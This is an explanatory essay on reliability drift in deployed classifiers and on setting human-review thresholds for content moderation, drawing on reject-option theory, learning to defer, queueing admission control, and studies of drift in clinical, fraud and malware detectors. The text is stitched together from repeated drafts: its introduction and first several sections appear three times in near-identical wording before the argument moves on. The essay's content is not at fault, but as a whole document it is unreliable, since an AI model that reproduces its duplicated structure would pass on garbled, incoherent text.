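# Reliability drift in deployed classifiers: the cost of automating a task when the error rate switches between regimes

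## What does it cost to let a classifier decide a task?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories, such as card payments into genuine and fraudulent, or social network posts into those that break the rules and those that don't. Organisations that receive more items than their staff can read let a classifier decide most of them and have people review the rest. The usual rules for dividing the work weigh the cost of a human review against the expected harm of a classifier error. Reliability drift is a change over time in how often a classifier errs on items given the same score as before. It changes the expected harm, so a decision that was worth leaving to the classifier last month may be worth sending to a person today.

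Content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from a platform, shows why classifiers and people have to divide the work. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. So a classifier has to go first. People still matter for the ambiguous cases. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Facebook's review system, gives the example of deciding whether someone is the target of bullying, which can depend heavily on context.

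### One post, two routes

When a post arrives, the classifier estimates the probability that it breaks the rules, makes a provisional decision to keep or remove it, and attaches a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the decision is more likely to be wrong. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026), which first set out the drift problem in the form discussed here, mentions one common choice of score, one minus the probability of the most likely category. A post that is 97% likely to be hate speech then has a risk score of 0.03, and a post at 60% has a score of 0.4. The score does not measure how harmful a post is. An obviously vile post has a score near zero because the decision to remove it is almost certainly right.

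The platform can now either automate the post, letting the classifier's decision stand, or escalate it to the queue for human review. Posts with a risk score at or above the escalation threshold go to reviewers, so lowering the threshold gives them more work.

Moderation teams often state the same rule in terms of the probability of harm. According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically use two fixed cut-offs, removing posts above the upper one, keeping posts below the lower one and reviewing those in between. With two categories and the risk score defined above, an escalation threshold of 0.1 means reviewing posts whose probability of harm is between 0.1 and 0.9.

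### The fixed-fee rule

Where should the threshold sit? Call the risk score *s* and let *c*(*s*) be the cost of automation, meaning the expected loss from errors if the platform automates a post with that score now. Let *f* be the fee for one human review, and assume for the moment that reviewers are always right and always available. Automating costs *c*(*s*) and escalating costs *f*, so the cheaper choice is to escalate whenever

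*c*(*s*) ≥ *f*.

If *s* is the true probability of error and every error costs the same amount *L*, then *c*(*s*) = *Ls* and the threshold is *f*/*L*. With a fee of 2 and a loss of 20 per error, the platform should escalate everything with at least a one-in-ten chance of error.

The rule still works when the two kinds of error have different costs, as they usually do. Suppose leaving a harmful post up costs 100, taking an innocent one down costs 10, and the review fee is still 2. Keeping a post is then cheaper than reviewing it only if the probability of harm is below 0.02, and removing it is cheaper than reviewing it only if that probability is above 0.8. The review band is lopsided, but its limits still come from comparing an expected loss with the fee. Wang and Rachev omit this asymmetry and attach a single cost curve to a single score, which is simpler and loses little for their purposes.

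The idea goes back at least to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input, now called the reject option. The abstract describes a tradeoff between the probabilities of error and rejection, and does not mention money. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* nonetheless credits the cost-based model to the same work, and the two formulations are easy to connect. If each rejection counts as *t* errors, classifying an input with error probability *s* adds *s* to the expected total and rejecting it adds *t*, so the system should reject when *s* exceeds *t*. No other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors on average, because any other rule must classify some input above the cut-off and reject some input below it, and swapping the two would reduce the expected number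 of errors. In the moderation example, *t* is *f*/*L*.

Chow's rule does not consider what happens to an input after rejection. Learning to defer, a later line of work in machine learning, accounts for the decision that follows. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) considered a model that can either predict or pass the case to an outside decision-maker. They replaced the constant penalty for a rejection with the decision-maker's actual loss on that case. For example, if a melanoma detector does badly on non-pigmented tumours but the doctor does even worse, the detector should predict despite its uncertainty. They also proved that the older approach is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same expected loss, *α*, on every case. Adding *α* to a constant deferral penalty then gives the old objective term for term.

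Wang and Rachev summarise this literature as assuming a fixed penalty for consulting an expert. That isn't quite right for Madras and colleagues, whose main contribution was an expert loss that varies from case to case. Their objective does leave out workload, so it treats consulting a doctor with forty patients waiting the same as consulting a doctor with none.

### Why a review costs more than its fee

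A fixed fee makes sense if the platform buys reviews one at a time from a large outside market. Most platforms instead have a team that can review only a limited number of posts an hour.

In Wang and Rachev's simulated moderation system, ten posts arrive per minute. Five reviewers handle 1.2 posts per minute each, or six together (the paper prints the total as 7.5, a multiplication error). A review costs 2, and while the classifier performs as calibrated, automating a post with score *s* costs 50*s*². The fixed-fee rule therefore puts the threshold at 0.2, where 50*s*² equals 2. About 66% of posts in the assumed distribution score above 0.2, so the rule sends reviewers 6.6 posts a minute when they can handle six. Although each decision is correct by the rule's own accounting, the backlog grows by some 33 posts an hour for as long as the platform follows it.

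Delays do harm well before a team has more work than hours. In a small illustrative example from Makhijani and colleagues, a proposed change moves an extra queue to reviewers in Texas, raising their work from 1,601 to 1,653 hours against 1,660 available, so utilisation goes from 96.4% to 99.6%. In their simulation, the average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). They caution that the results plotted in the paper are only directional, and I would treat the sevenfold increase the same way. Still, queueing theory predicts a sharp rise, because a team with almost no slack recovers very slowly from any burst of arrivals.

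## What does it cost to let a classifier decide a task?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories, such as genuine and fraudulent card payments, or social network posts that do and don't break the rules. Organisations that receive more items than their staff can review let a classifier decide most of them and have people decide the rest. The rules for dividing the work usually compare the cost of a human review with the expected harm of a classifier error. Reliability drift is a change over time in how often a classifier errs on items with the same score. It changes the expected harm, so a decision that was worth leaving to the classifier last month may be worth sending to a person today.

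Content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from a platform, is a task that classifiers and people have to share. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. A classifier therefore has to go first, but people still matter for the ambiguous cases. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Facebook's own review system, gives the example of deciding whether someone is the target of bullying, which can depend heavily on context.

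### One post, two routes

When a post arrives, the classifier estimates the probability that it breaks the rules, makes a provisional decision to keep or remove it, and attaches a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher when that decision is more likely to be wrong. Wang and Rachev (2026), who proposed treating the cost of machine errors as something that switches over time, mention in *Operating Imperfect AI* that the score can be computed as one minus the probability of the most likely category. A post that is 97% likely to be hate speech then has a risk score of 0.03, and a post at 60% has a score of 0.4. The score does not measure how harmful a post is. An obviously vile post has a score near zero because the decision to remove it is almost certainly right.

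The platform can either automate the post, letting the classifier's decision stand without human review, or escalate it to the human review queue. It escalates posts with risk scores at or above the escalation threshold, so lowering the threshold gives reviewers more work.

Moderation teams often state the same rule in terms of harm. According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically remove posts that score above one fixed cut-off, keep posts that score below a second, lower one and review those in between. When there are two categories and the score is a probability of harm, an escalation threshold of 0.1 means reviewing posts that score between 0.1 and 0.9.

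### The fixed-fee rule

Where should the threshold sit? Call the risk score *s* and let *c*(*s*) be the cost of automation, meaning the expected loss from errors if the platform automates a post with that score now. Let *f* be the fee for one human review, and assume for the moment that reviewers are always right and always available. Automating costs *c*(*s*) and escalating costs *f*, so the platform should escalate whenever

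*c*(*s*) ≥ *f*.

If *s* is the true probability of error and every error costs *L*, then *c*(*s*) = *Ls* and the threshold is *f*/*L*. With a fee of 2 and a loss of 20 per error, the platform should escalate everything with at least a one-in-ten chance of being wrong.

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same, but the rule still works when they differ. For example, leaving a harmful post up might cost 100 and taking an innocent one down 10, with the review fee still at 2. Keeping a post is then cheaper than reviewing it only if the probability of harm is below 0.02, and removing it is cheaper only if that probability is above 0.8. The review band becomes lopsided, but the platform still compares an expected loss with a fee. Wang and Rachev leave out this asymmetry and attach a single cost curve to a single score.

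The idea goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input, now called the reject option. Its abstract describes a tradeoff between the probabilities of error and rejection, not money, but *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model to the same work. To get from the tradeoff to a cost, count each rejection as *t* errors. Classifying an input with error probability *s* adds *s* to the expected number of errors, while rejecting it adds *t*, so the system should reject when *s* exceeds *t*. No other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors on average, since any other rule must classify some input above the cut-off and reject some input below it, and swapping the two would reduce the expected number of errors. In the moderation example,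 *t* is *f*/*L*.

Chow's rule does not cover what happens to an input after it is rejected. Later work on learning to defer does. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) considered a model that can either predict or pass the case to an outside decision-maker. They replaced the constant penalty for a rejection with the decision-maker's loss on that case. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented tumours. If the doctor does even worse on them, it may be better to let the detector predict despite its uncertainty. They also proved that the older approach is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same loss, *α*, on every case. Adding *α* to a constant deferral penalty then gives the old objective term for term.

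Wang and Rachev summarise this literature as assuming a fixed penalty for consulting an expert. That is not quite accurate for Madras and colleagues, whose main contribution was an expert loss that varies from case to case. Their objective does omit workload, so the penalty for consulting a doctor is the same whether forty patients are waiting or none.

### Why a review costs more than its fee

A fixed fee makes sense if the platform buys reviews one at a time from a large outside market. It makes less sense if the platform has its own team, because the team can review only so many posts an hour.

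In Wang and Rachev's simulated moderation system, ten posts arrive per minute. Five reviewers handle 1.2 posts per minute each, or six together (the paper gives 7.5, a multiplication error). A review costs 2, and while the classifier performs as calibrated, automating a post with score *s* costs 50*s*². The fixed-fee rule therefore puts the threshold at 0.2, where the two costs are equal. But about 66% of posts in their assumed distribution of scores lie above 0.2, so the rule sends reviewers about 6.6 posts a minute when they can handle six. The backlog grows by about 33 posts an hour for as long as the platform follows the rule, even though each escalation looked worthwhile when the platform compared the two costs.

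Delays do damage well before a team has more work than it can handle. In a small planning example from Makhijani and colleagues, a platform considers moving an extra queue to its reviewers in Texas. The move would raise their workload from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, out of 1,660 available, and their utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. In the simulation, the average time from a job's arrival to its decision rises from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). Makhijani and colleagues caution that the plots in their paper are only directional, so the exact size of the increase probably means little. But queueing theory does predict a steep rise, because a team with almost no slack recovers very slowly from any burst of arrivals.

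The delay cost of sending one more post to the team depends on how many are already there. If the platform raises the threshold to 0.243, the flow to the team falls to 5.5 posts a minute, and the team reduces its backlog by half a post a minute. For simplicity, this example treats the five reviewers as one fast reviewer. When a post joins ten others, the eleven take 22 minutes on average to clear, and during that time the queue is one post longer than it would otherwise have been. Wang and Rachev charge 0.5 per minute for each post in the queue, so the extra post adds 11 in delay costs on top of its fee of 2. If the team had been idle when the post arrived, it would have added only 1 in delay costs.

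Economists call the unbilled cost of using a scarce resource its shadow price. Here, the shadow price of capacity is the expected future cost of adding one more task to the human queue, which is the difference between the expected totals with and without that task. The platform should therefore compare the cost of automation with the fee plus the shadow price. In the example, it should escalate posts scoring about 0.24 or higher when the team is idle, but about 0.51 or higher when the team has ten posts. These thresholds are somewhat too high for a long queue, because raising the threshold as the queue grows also slows arrivals, so the backlog clears sooner than it would at the constant 5.5 arrivals a minute I assumed.

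## What does it cost to let a classifier decide a task?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories, such as card payments into genuine and fraudulent, or social network posts into those that break the rules and those that don't. Organisations that receive more items than their staff can read let a classifier decide most of them and have people review the rest. The usual rules for dividing the work weigh the cost of a human review against the expected harm of a machine error. Reliability drift is a change over time in how often a classifier errs on items with the same score. It changes the expected harm, so a decision that was worth leaving to the classifier last month may need human review today.

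Content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from a platform, has to be divided between classifiers and people. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. A classifier therefore has to go first, but people still matter for the ambiguous cases. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Facebook's own review system, gives the example of deciding whether someone is being bullied, which can depend heavily on context.

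### One post, two routes

When a post arrives, the classifier estimates the probability that it breaks the rules, makes a provisional decision to keep or remove it, and attaches a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher when that decision is more likely to be wrong. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, the paper that proposed treating the cost of machine errors as something that switches over time, mention one minus the probability of the most likely category as one way to compute the score. A post that is 97% likely to be hate speech then has a risk score of 0.03, and a post at 60% has a score of 0.4. The score doesn't measure harm, so the most obviously vile post has a score near zero because the decision to remove it is almost certainly right.

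The platform can now automate the post, letting the classifier's decision stand, or escalate it to the queue for human review. Posts with a risk score at or above the escalation threshold go to people, so lowering the threshold gives them more posts to review.

Moderation teams often state the same rule in terms of the probability of harm. According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically use two fixed cut-offs, removing posts above the upper one, keeping posts below the lower one and reviewing the rest. With two categories and this kind of risk score, an escalation threshold of 0.1 means reviewing posts whose probability of harm is between 0.1 and 0.9.

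### The fixed-fee rule

Where should the threshold sit? Call the risk score *s* and let *c*(*s*) be the cost of automation, meaning the expected loss from errors if the platform automates a post with that score now. Let *f* be the fee for one human review, and assume for the moment that reviewers are always right and always available. Automating costs *c*(*s*) and escalating costs *f*, so the platform should escalate whenever

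*c*(*s*) ≥ *f*.

If *s* is the true probability of error and every error costs the same amount *L*, then *c*(*s*) = *Ls* and the threshold is *f*/*L*. With a fee of 2 and a loss of 20 per error, the platform should escalate every task the classifier has at least a one-in-ten chance of getting wrong.

The rule still works when the two kinds of error have different costs, as they usually do. If leaving a harmful post up costs 100, taking an innocent one down costs 10, and the review fee is still 2, then keeping a post is cheaper than reviewing it only if the probability of harm is below 0.02, and removing it is cheaper only if that probability is above 0.8. The review band becomes lopsided, but the platform still compares an expected loss with a fee. Wang and Rachev leave out this asymmetry and attach a single cost curve to a single score.

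The idea appears in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input, now called the reject option. Its abstract describes a tradeoff between the probabilities of error and rejection, not a cost in money. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* nonetheless credits the cost-based model to the same work, and the model follows easily from the tradeoff. Suppose each rejection counts as *t* errors. Classifying an input with error probability *s* then adds *s* to the expected total, while rejecting it adds *t*, so the system should reject when *s* exceeds *t*. No other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors on average, since any other rule must classify some input above the cut-off and reject some input below it, and swapping those decisions would reduce the expected errors.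 In the moderation example, *t* is *f*/*L*.

Chow's rule does not cover what happens to an input after it is rejected. Later machine learning work on learning to defer does. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) considered a model that can either predict or pass the input to an outside decision-maker. They replaced the constant penalty for a rejection with the decision-maker's loss on that input. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented tumours. If the doctor does even worse on them, it may be better to let the detector predict despite its uncertainty. They also proved that the older approach is the special case in which the decision-maker has the same loss, *α*, on every input. The two objectives are then identical, with the rejection penalty equal to *α* plus a constant deferral penalty.

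Wang and Rachev summarise this literature as assuming a fixed cost for consulting an expert. That isn't quite right for Madras and colleagues, whose main contribution was an expert loss that varies from case to case. But their objective leaves out workload, so consulting a doctor has the same cost whether forty patients are waiting or none.

### Why a review costs more than its fee

A fixed fee makes sense if the platform buys reviews one at a time from a large outside market. It makes less sense if the platform has its own team, because the team can review only so many posts an hour.

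Wang and Rachev simulate a moderation system in which ten posts arrive per minute and five reviewers handle 1.2 posts per minute each, or six together (the paper prints the total as 7.5, a multiplication error). A review costs 2, and while the classifier performs as calibrated, automating a post with score *s* costs 50*s*². The fixed-fee rule therefore sets the threshold at 0.2, where the two costs are equal. About 66% of posts in their assumed distribution score above 0.2, so the rule sends reviewers roughly 6.6 posts a minute when they can handle six. The backlog grows by about 33 posts an hour for as long as the platform follows the rule, even though each escalation looks worthwhile on its own.

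Delays become harmful well before a team is formally overloaded. In a small planning example from Makhijani and colleagues, a platform considers moving an extra queue to its reviewers in Texas. The change raises the workload from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, against 1,660 hours of reviewer time, so utilisation rises from 96.4% to 99.6%. In their simulation, the average time from a job's arrival to its decision rises from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). They caution that their plots are only directional, so the exact multiple probably means little. But queueing theory also predicts a sharp rise, because a team with almost no slack recovers very slowly from any burst of arrivals.

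If the platform raises the threshold to 0.243, the flow to the team falls to 5.5 posts a minute, and the team reduces its backlog by half a post a minute. If we treat the five reviewers as one fast reviewer, a post that joins ten others makes the queue one post longer for an average of 22 minutes, the time it takes to clear all eleven at that pace. Wang and Rachev charge 0.5 per minute for each post in the queue, so the extra post causes 11 in delay costs on top of its fee of 2. If the team had been idle when the post arrived, the delay costs would have been 1.

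Economists call such a figure a shadow price, meaning the real cost of using a scarce resource, even if nobody is billed for it. Here the shadow price of capacity is the amount by which adding one more task to the human queue raises expected future costs. It is then sensible to compare the cost of automation with the fee *plus* the shadow price. In the example, the platform should escalate posts that score about 0.24 or higher when the team is idle, but only those that score about 0.51 or higher when the team already has ten posts. The 0.51 threshold is somewhat too high because it assumes that posts reach the team at a constant 5.5 a minute. A platform that raises its threshold as the queue grows sends the team fewer posts, so the backlog clears sooner.

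The shadow price covers more than waiting. Bray (2026), in *An Ω(log(N)/N) Lookahead is Sufficient to Bound Costs*, studies a system with no queue, in which high-paying and low-paying customers compete for a fixed number of servers. Accepting a low-paying customer may mean turning away a high-paying one who arrives a moment later, and the manager cannot know whether it will. A moderation team takes the same risk when it starts reviewing a borderline joke shortly before a wave of credible threats arrives.

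Computing the shadow price exactly requires a forecast of everything that might arrive. Lykouris and Weng, who added a review queue to learning to defer two years before Wang and Rachev, instead use the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Their rule admits a post to review if its expected loss without review, suitably weighted, exceeds that number.

### Rejection in two literatures

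Queueing theorists have studied this kind of decision since the 1960s under the name of admission control, but they use "reject" differently from Chow. In classification, the machine rejects a task by handing it to a person, whereas in queueing, a manager rejects a task by refusing it entry to the queue. Jacobovic and Stiebel (2026), in *When does admission control reduce congestion?*, give the example of a call centre that restricts access at peak times. In moderation, the two senses are opposites, because the classifier rejects an escalated post and the queue accepts it. When the queue rejects a post, the classifier's decision on it stands, so Wang and Rachev's "cost of rejection", which uses the queueing sense, means the cost of automation.

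With that translation, the classical results carry over fairly directly. The reward for admitting a customer becomes the error cost that a review avoids, minus the fee. Miller (1969), in *A Queueing Reward System with Several Customer Classes*, analysed a system with several servers and several customer classes, each with its own fixed reward. As *Optimal Admission and Routing with Congestion-Sensitive Customer Classes* restates the result, the best policy gives each class a limit on how crowded the system may be, and a class with a higher reward never has a stricter limit than a class with a lower one. Moderators would therefore take the riskiest posts whenever anyone is free, and milder ones only when several people are. Miller's limits apply to the number of busy servers, not to queue length as Wang and Rachev describe them, because the model has no waiting room, as *The Value of Service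 Rate Flexibility in an M/M/1 Queue* (2012) notes.

Shaler Stidham added the cost of waiting in *Socially and Individually Optimal Control of Arrivals to a GI/M/1 Queue* (1978). In his model, rewards vary randomly from customer to customer, much as risk scores vary from post to post, and the cost of holding customers rises ever more steeply with their number. He compared customers who decide for themselves whether to join with a planner who decides for everyone. Both accept less readily as the queue grows, but the planner accepts less readily than the customers would, because customers ignore the delay they cause to people behind them. This difference is the reason for charging a toll, and in content moderation the shadow price serves as that toll. In *Optimal control of admission to a queueing system* (1985), Stidham reviewed the existing models and the methods for showing that the best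 policy can often be defined by one or more "critical numbers", which correspond to an escalation threshold.

### The two constants

These rules usually fix both the fee for a review and the expected error cost of automating a task with a given score. The fixed fee has drawn plenty of criticism. Queueing models add a congestion cost to it, and Lykouris and Weng also let arrivals and the number of reviewers fluctuate. But their model still gives each type of post a fixed distribution of harm, which the platform doesn't know at the start. Miller also keeps the rewards for each class constant.

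The second constant has received less attention. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities behind it contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes. This helps when a classifier's scores are wrong in a stable way. Wang and Rachev instead treat the cost of automation as "a stochastic process", so a post with a score of 0.2 may be worth automating in the morning and worth a reviewer's time in the afternoon, even though the queue is no shorter. Reliability drift concerns this changing cost.

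## How does the reliability of deployed classifiers change over time?

Wang and Rachev base their proposal on a classifier that stays in a stable regime for a while, jumps to a drift regime with a higher error rate at the same risk score, and later returns to the stable regime. A classifier that gets slightly worse every month until someone retrains it would not follow this pattern.

Measurements show that reliability tends to drop suddenly when software or a data feed breaks, and to recover once engineers repair the fault, which takes anywhere from a few hours to about a month. Slower changes, in the outside world or in how an organisation records its data, tend to reduce reliability over months or years, and it seems that classifiers rarely recover from these without retraining.

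Some of these measurements come from live systems and others from replays, in which researchers train a classifier on the early part of a set of dated records and test it on the later part. Replays can cover decades, but researchers usually clean the data and run the same code throughout, which removes most of the faults that cause sudden drops in live systems. Replays therefore probably make drift look more gradual than it is.

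### Three causes

The inputs to a classifier can change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call this covariate shift. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured it in payment transactions. Depending on the period, 54% to 70% of the 376 recorded features were distributed differently than in the training period, but a statistical test detected no change in how those features related to fraud.

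A change in the mix of inputs can alter the error rate at a fixed risk score, because real scores are at best right on average. If the score were the exact probability of error for each post, a new mix would change only how many posts received each score. Suppose instead that half the posts scoring 0.2 are full of slang and the classifier gets 30% of them wrong, while the other half are plain and it gets 10% of them wrong. The average is 20%, which matches the score. If slang-heavy posts grow to three quarters of the group, the error rate at that score rises to 25%, even though no individual post has become harder to classify.

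The right answer for a given input can also change, which is called concept drift. Holzinger and Colletti give the example of a classifier that has to sort American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 by sex. Long hair is much weaker evidence that the student is a girl in a 1975 portrait than in a 1955 one. In moderation, a harmless phrase can turn into a coded insult, and a classifier that learned the old meaning will keep approving it with full confidence.

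A change in the software or data pipeline can make a classifier less reliable even when the world stays the same. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, changed the access permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). A query then returned duplicate rows, which more than doubled the number of features in a file that the company's bot classifier reads. The file exceeded a limit of 200 features, which crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's software. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. If a customer had read that zero as near-certainty and computed a risk score from it, an escalation rule would have escalated none of these errors.

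A language model's provider can break a classifier in a similar way by updating the model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) considers a toxicity classifier that takes embeddings as input, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. After an update, the same post produces different numbers, but the classifier was trained on the old ones. The paper simulates such updates by adding noise to the embeddings or rotating them, so its results illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often real updates break classifiers.

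### Three shapes

Drift from any of these causes can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Cloudflare's scores failed within minutes, whereas slang usually changes over months. Recurring drift returns to an earlier state, as when a platform's users post differently every December. A regime model suits changes that are sudden and then reverse.

How a classifier's reliability appears to change also depends on how often someone measures it. A bad week barely changes a yearly average, and a decline spread over ten months looks like a single drop in yearly figures.

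### Clinical systems in use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on gradual decline. It followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their decision thresholds during that time.

Kopanitsa measured AUROC and calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. The calibration slope compares predicted risks with observed ones. It is 1 when the predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate, and below 1 when they are too extreme. The figures below are for validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and the rest of the study.

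| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Calibration is the property that matters for an escalation threshold, and in systems A and B it fell well before AUROC did. System A's final slope of 0.71 came with an intercept of −0.36. If both numbers come from the same logistic fit, then

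log-odds of the observed risk = −0.36 + 0.71 × log-odds of the predicted risk.

After the drift, AUROC had changed by only 0.04, but a predicted risk of 2% corresponded to an observed risk of about 4.2%, and a predicted risk of 80% to about 65%. If a hospital had automated "no deterioration" decisions at a risk score of 0.02, its error rate on them would have roughly doubled. For "will deteriorate" decisions at a score of 0.8, the error rate would have risen from 20% to about 35%.

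The decline was gradual. In the rolling averages, the calibration problem persisted once it appeared, and Kopanitsa reports no return to the earlier level. But the study excluded systems retrained during the period, so it could not observe recovery through retraining, and a fault that lasted a few hours would not show up in its monthly estimates.

Missing inputs tracked the decline much more closely than changes in patient demographics did. When Kopanitsa put all indicators on a common scale, the coefficients linking missing inputs to the calibration slope ranged from −0.42 to −0.21 across the four systems. Those for demographics ranged from −0.06 to −0.03, and none was distinguishable from zero. In systems A and B, the inputs that were increasingly missing were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation. These are associations, but they suggest that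 a data pipeline can degrade gradually as well as fail suddenly.

A regime model may be unnecessary for a decline this slow. In the moderation example, a queue of eleven posts clears in 22 minutes, and six months is about 12,000 times as long. A platform could re-estimate its cost curve every month or so and treat it as constant in between, if it learned the right answers quickly enough.

### Fraud and malware in replay

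Ozechi's replay study of fraud detection appears at first to show the same kind of steady decline. Ozechi trained a detector on the earliest 60% of transactions and tested it, without retraining, on four later windows of 59,054 transactions each. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are right, fell from 0.27 to 0.20.

Part of that fall occurred because fraud became rarer, going from 4.32% of transactions in the first window to 3.75% in the last. This lowers F1 even if the detector catches the same share of frauds and raises false alarms at the same rate. For plausible combinations of those rates, this effect alone would take F1 from 0.27 to about 0.25. It can't explain the rest of the fall, because F1 fell again in the last window, when fraud was more common than in the third.

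Ozechi also trained a new detector on each of the four windows. The new detectors' F1 scores were 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the old detector's, so retraining slowed the loss but did not stop it. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining, because Ozechi tested every new detector on all four windows, including those before its training window. The best score in the first window, 0.30, came from a detector trained on the third window, which no bank could have had at the time. In the last window, the same detector scored 0.22 and the old one scored 0.20, a gain that a bank could have achieved.

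Even the detector trained on the last window did worse on that window than on the first, which suggests that the decline came more from the later fraud being harder to find than from the original detector's age. The detectors also flagged unusual transactions without learning from labelled fraud. When Ozechi trained a Random Forest, a standard classifier that does learn from labels, on the same period, its AUROC did not drop significantly in any window, so drift in the data does not always make a classifier's performance drift.

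Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, ran a longer replay on detectors of malware-generated domain names. Some malware generates many domain names so that infected computers can reach its operators even after defenders block a few of them. Lee and colleagues trained their own detector and several rivals on names from 2017 to 2019, then tested them on names from each year from 2020 to 2025.

The detector missed 4.0% of malicious names in 2020 and 6.7% in 2025, with most of the increase between 2023 and 2024. Its false alarm rate rose even more abruptly. It wrongly flagged between 3.1% and 4.0% of legitimate names every year through 2023, then 8.8% in 2024 and 9.7% in 2025. The false alarm rates of eight of the rival detectors also jumped between 2023 and 2024, by factors of 1.7 to 2.4.

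Lee and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to new naming habits among legitimate sites. They may be right, but the test data also changed. The number of malware families in the collection rose from 81 to 148 in 2024, which may help explain the missed detections but can't have affected the false alarms, since those depend only on legitimate names. The legitimate sample also shrank, from about 15.6 million names in 2022 to 4.7 million in 2023 and 1.9 million in 2024. Because nearly every detector got worse in the same year, a change in the test is at least as plausible an explanation as a change in the web. If the jump was real, it looks like a move to a new level, because it didn't reverse in 2025.

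One detector, a version of the language model Llama 3 that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, did not drift. It wrongly flagged about 20% of legitimate names and missed about 19% of malicious ones in every year. A platform using it could safely assume a constant, though very high, cost of automation.

Retraining helped here too, but not for long. Detectors trained on data from 2023 started with low error rates and deteriorated within a year or two. If an operator retrained every year, error rates would fall after each retraining and then climb again. This is a kind of return to low error rates, but its timing depends on the operator's schedule, and choosing that schedule is a separate problem.

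### Do better classifiers decay faster?

Holzinger and Colletti compared many types of neural network on the school portraits, Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts. They trained each network on all the data up to a given date and tested it on later periods. On the portraits, the most accurate networks scored about 92.8% on the period covered by their training data and nearly 14 points lower on later years. A much simpler network started at 69.3% and lost only 7.1 points.

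They think the stronger networks rely on fine details, such as the area around the eyes, which separate the classes well in one era and poorly in another. The Amazon reviews showed a similar pattern. On the abstracts, all the networks trained for the task started within a point of one another and lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points, probably because the pretrained language model they were built on already captured the topics.

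A classifier that decays faster can still perform better. After losing 14 points, the best portrait classifiers still averaged about 79% on later years, compared with 62% for the simple one. But the better classifier may cause more trouble for an organisation that uses a fixed escalation threshold, because its error rate moves further from the rate on which the threshold was based.

These curves can't show whether reliability changes in jumps, because Holzinger and Colletti averaged over many training dates, and an average of sudden drops at different times looks like a smooth decline. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* has the same problem with its summary figures. It tested small language models on radiology reports from 2018 to 2022, and one of the better models had a mean F1 of 0.893 over 90-day windows, with a standard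 deviation of 0.055. A steady decline of 0.19 over the whole period would produce that standard deviation, and so would equal time at two levels 0.11 apart.

### Recovery without repair

In a study of forecasting models at the bank ING, one example showed reliability recovering without retraining. The study, *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025), replayed about nine months of records from eight machines, with one series for processor use and one for memory use on each. The models predicted the following two weeks of use. Because they were not classifiers, the study provides a contrasting pattern of change in reliability but no evidence about risk scores.

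Without retraining, errors on most of the processor series stayed roughly level. Errors on five of the eight memory series grew gradually, while others jumped. On one processor series, the error rose sharply in the first weeks and then fell back, apparently because the machine's workload had returned to its earlier pattern, which made the old model accurate again. A regime model can describe that series well, but it was one of sixteen series.

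The best-known figure on model ageing comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance, simulated 20,000 deployments for each pair, and found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. The deployments were all simulated, the models all predicted quantities such as temperatures and delays, and the team deliberately chose datasets without missing records or abrupt changes. The study therefore doesn't show that 91% of deployed AI systems degrade, although writers sometimes quote it that way.

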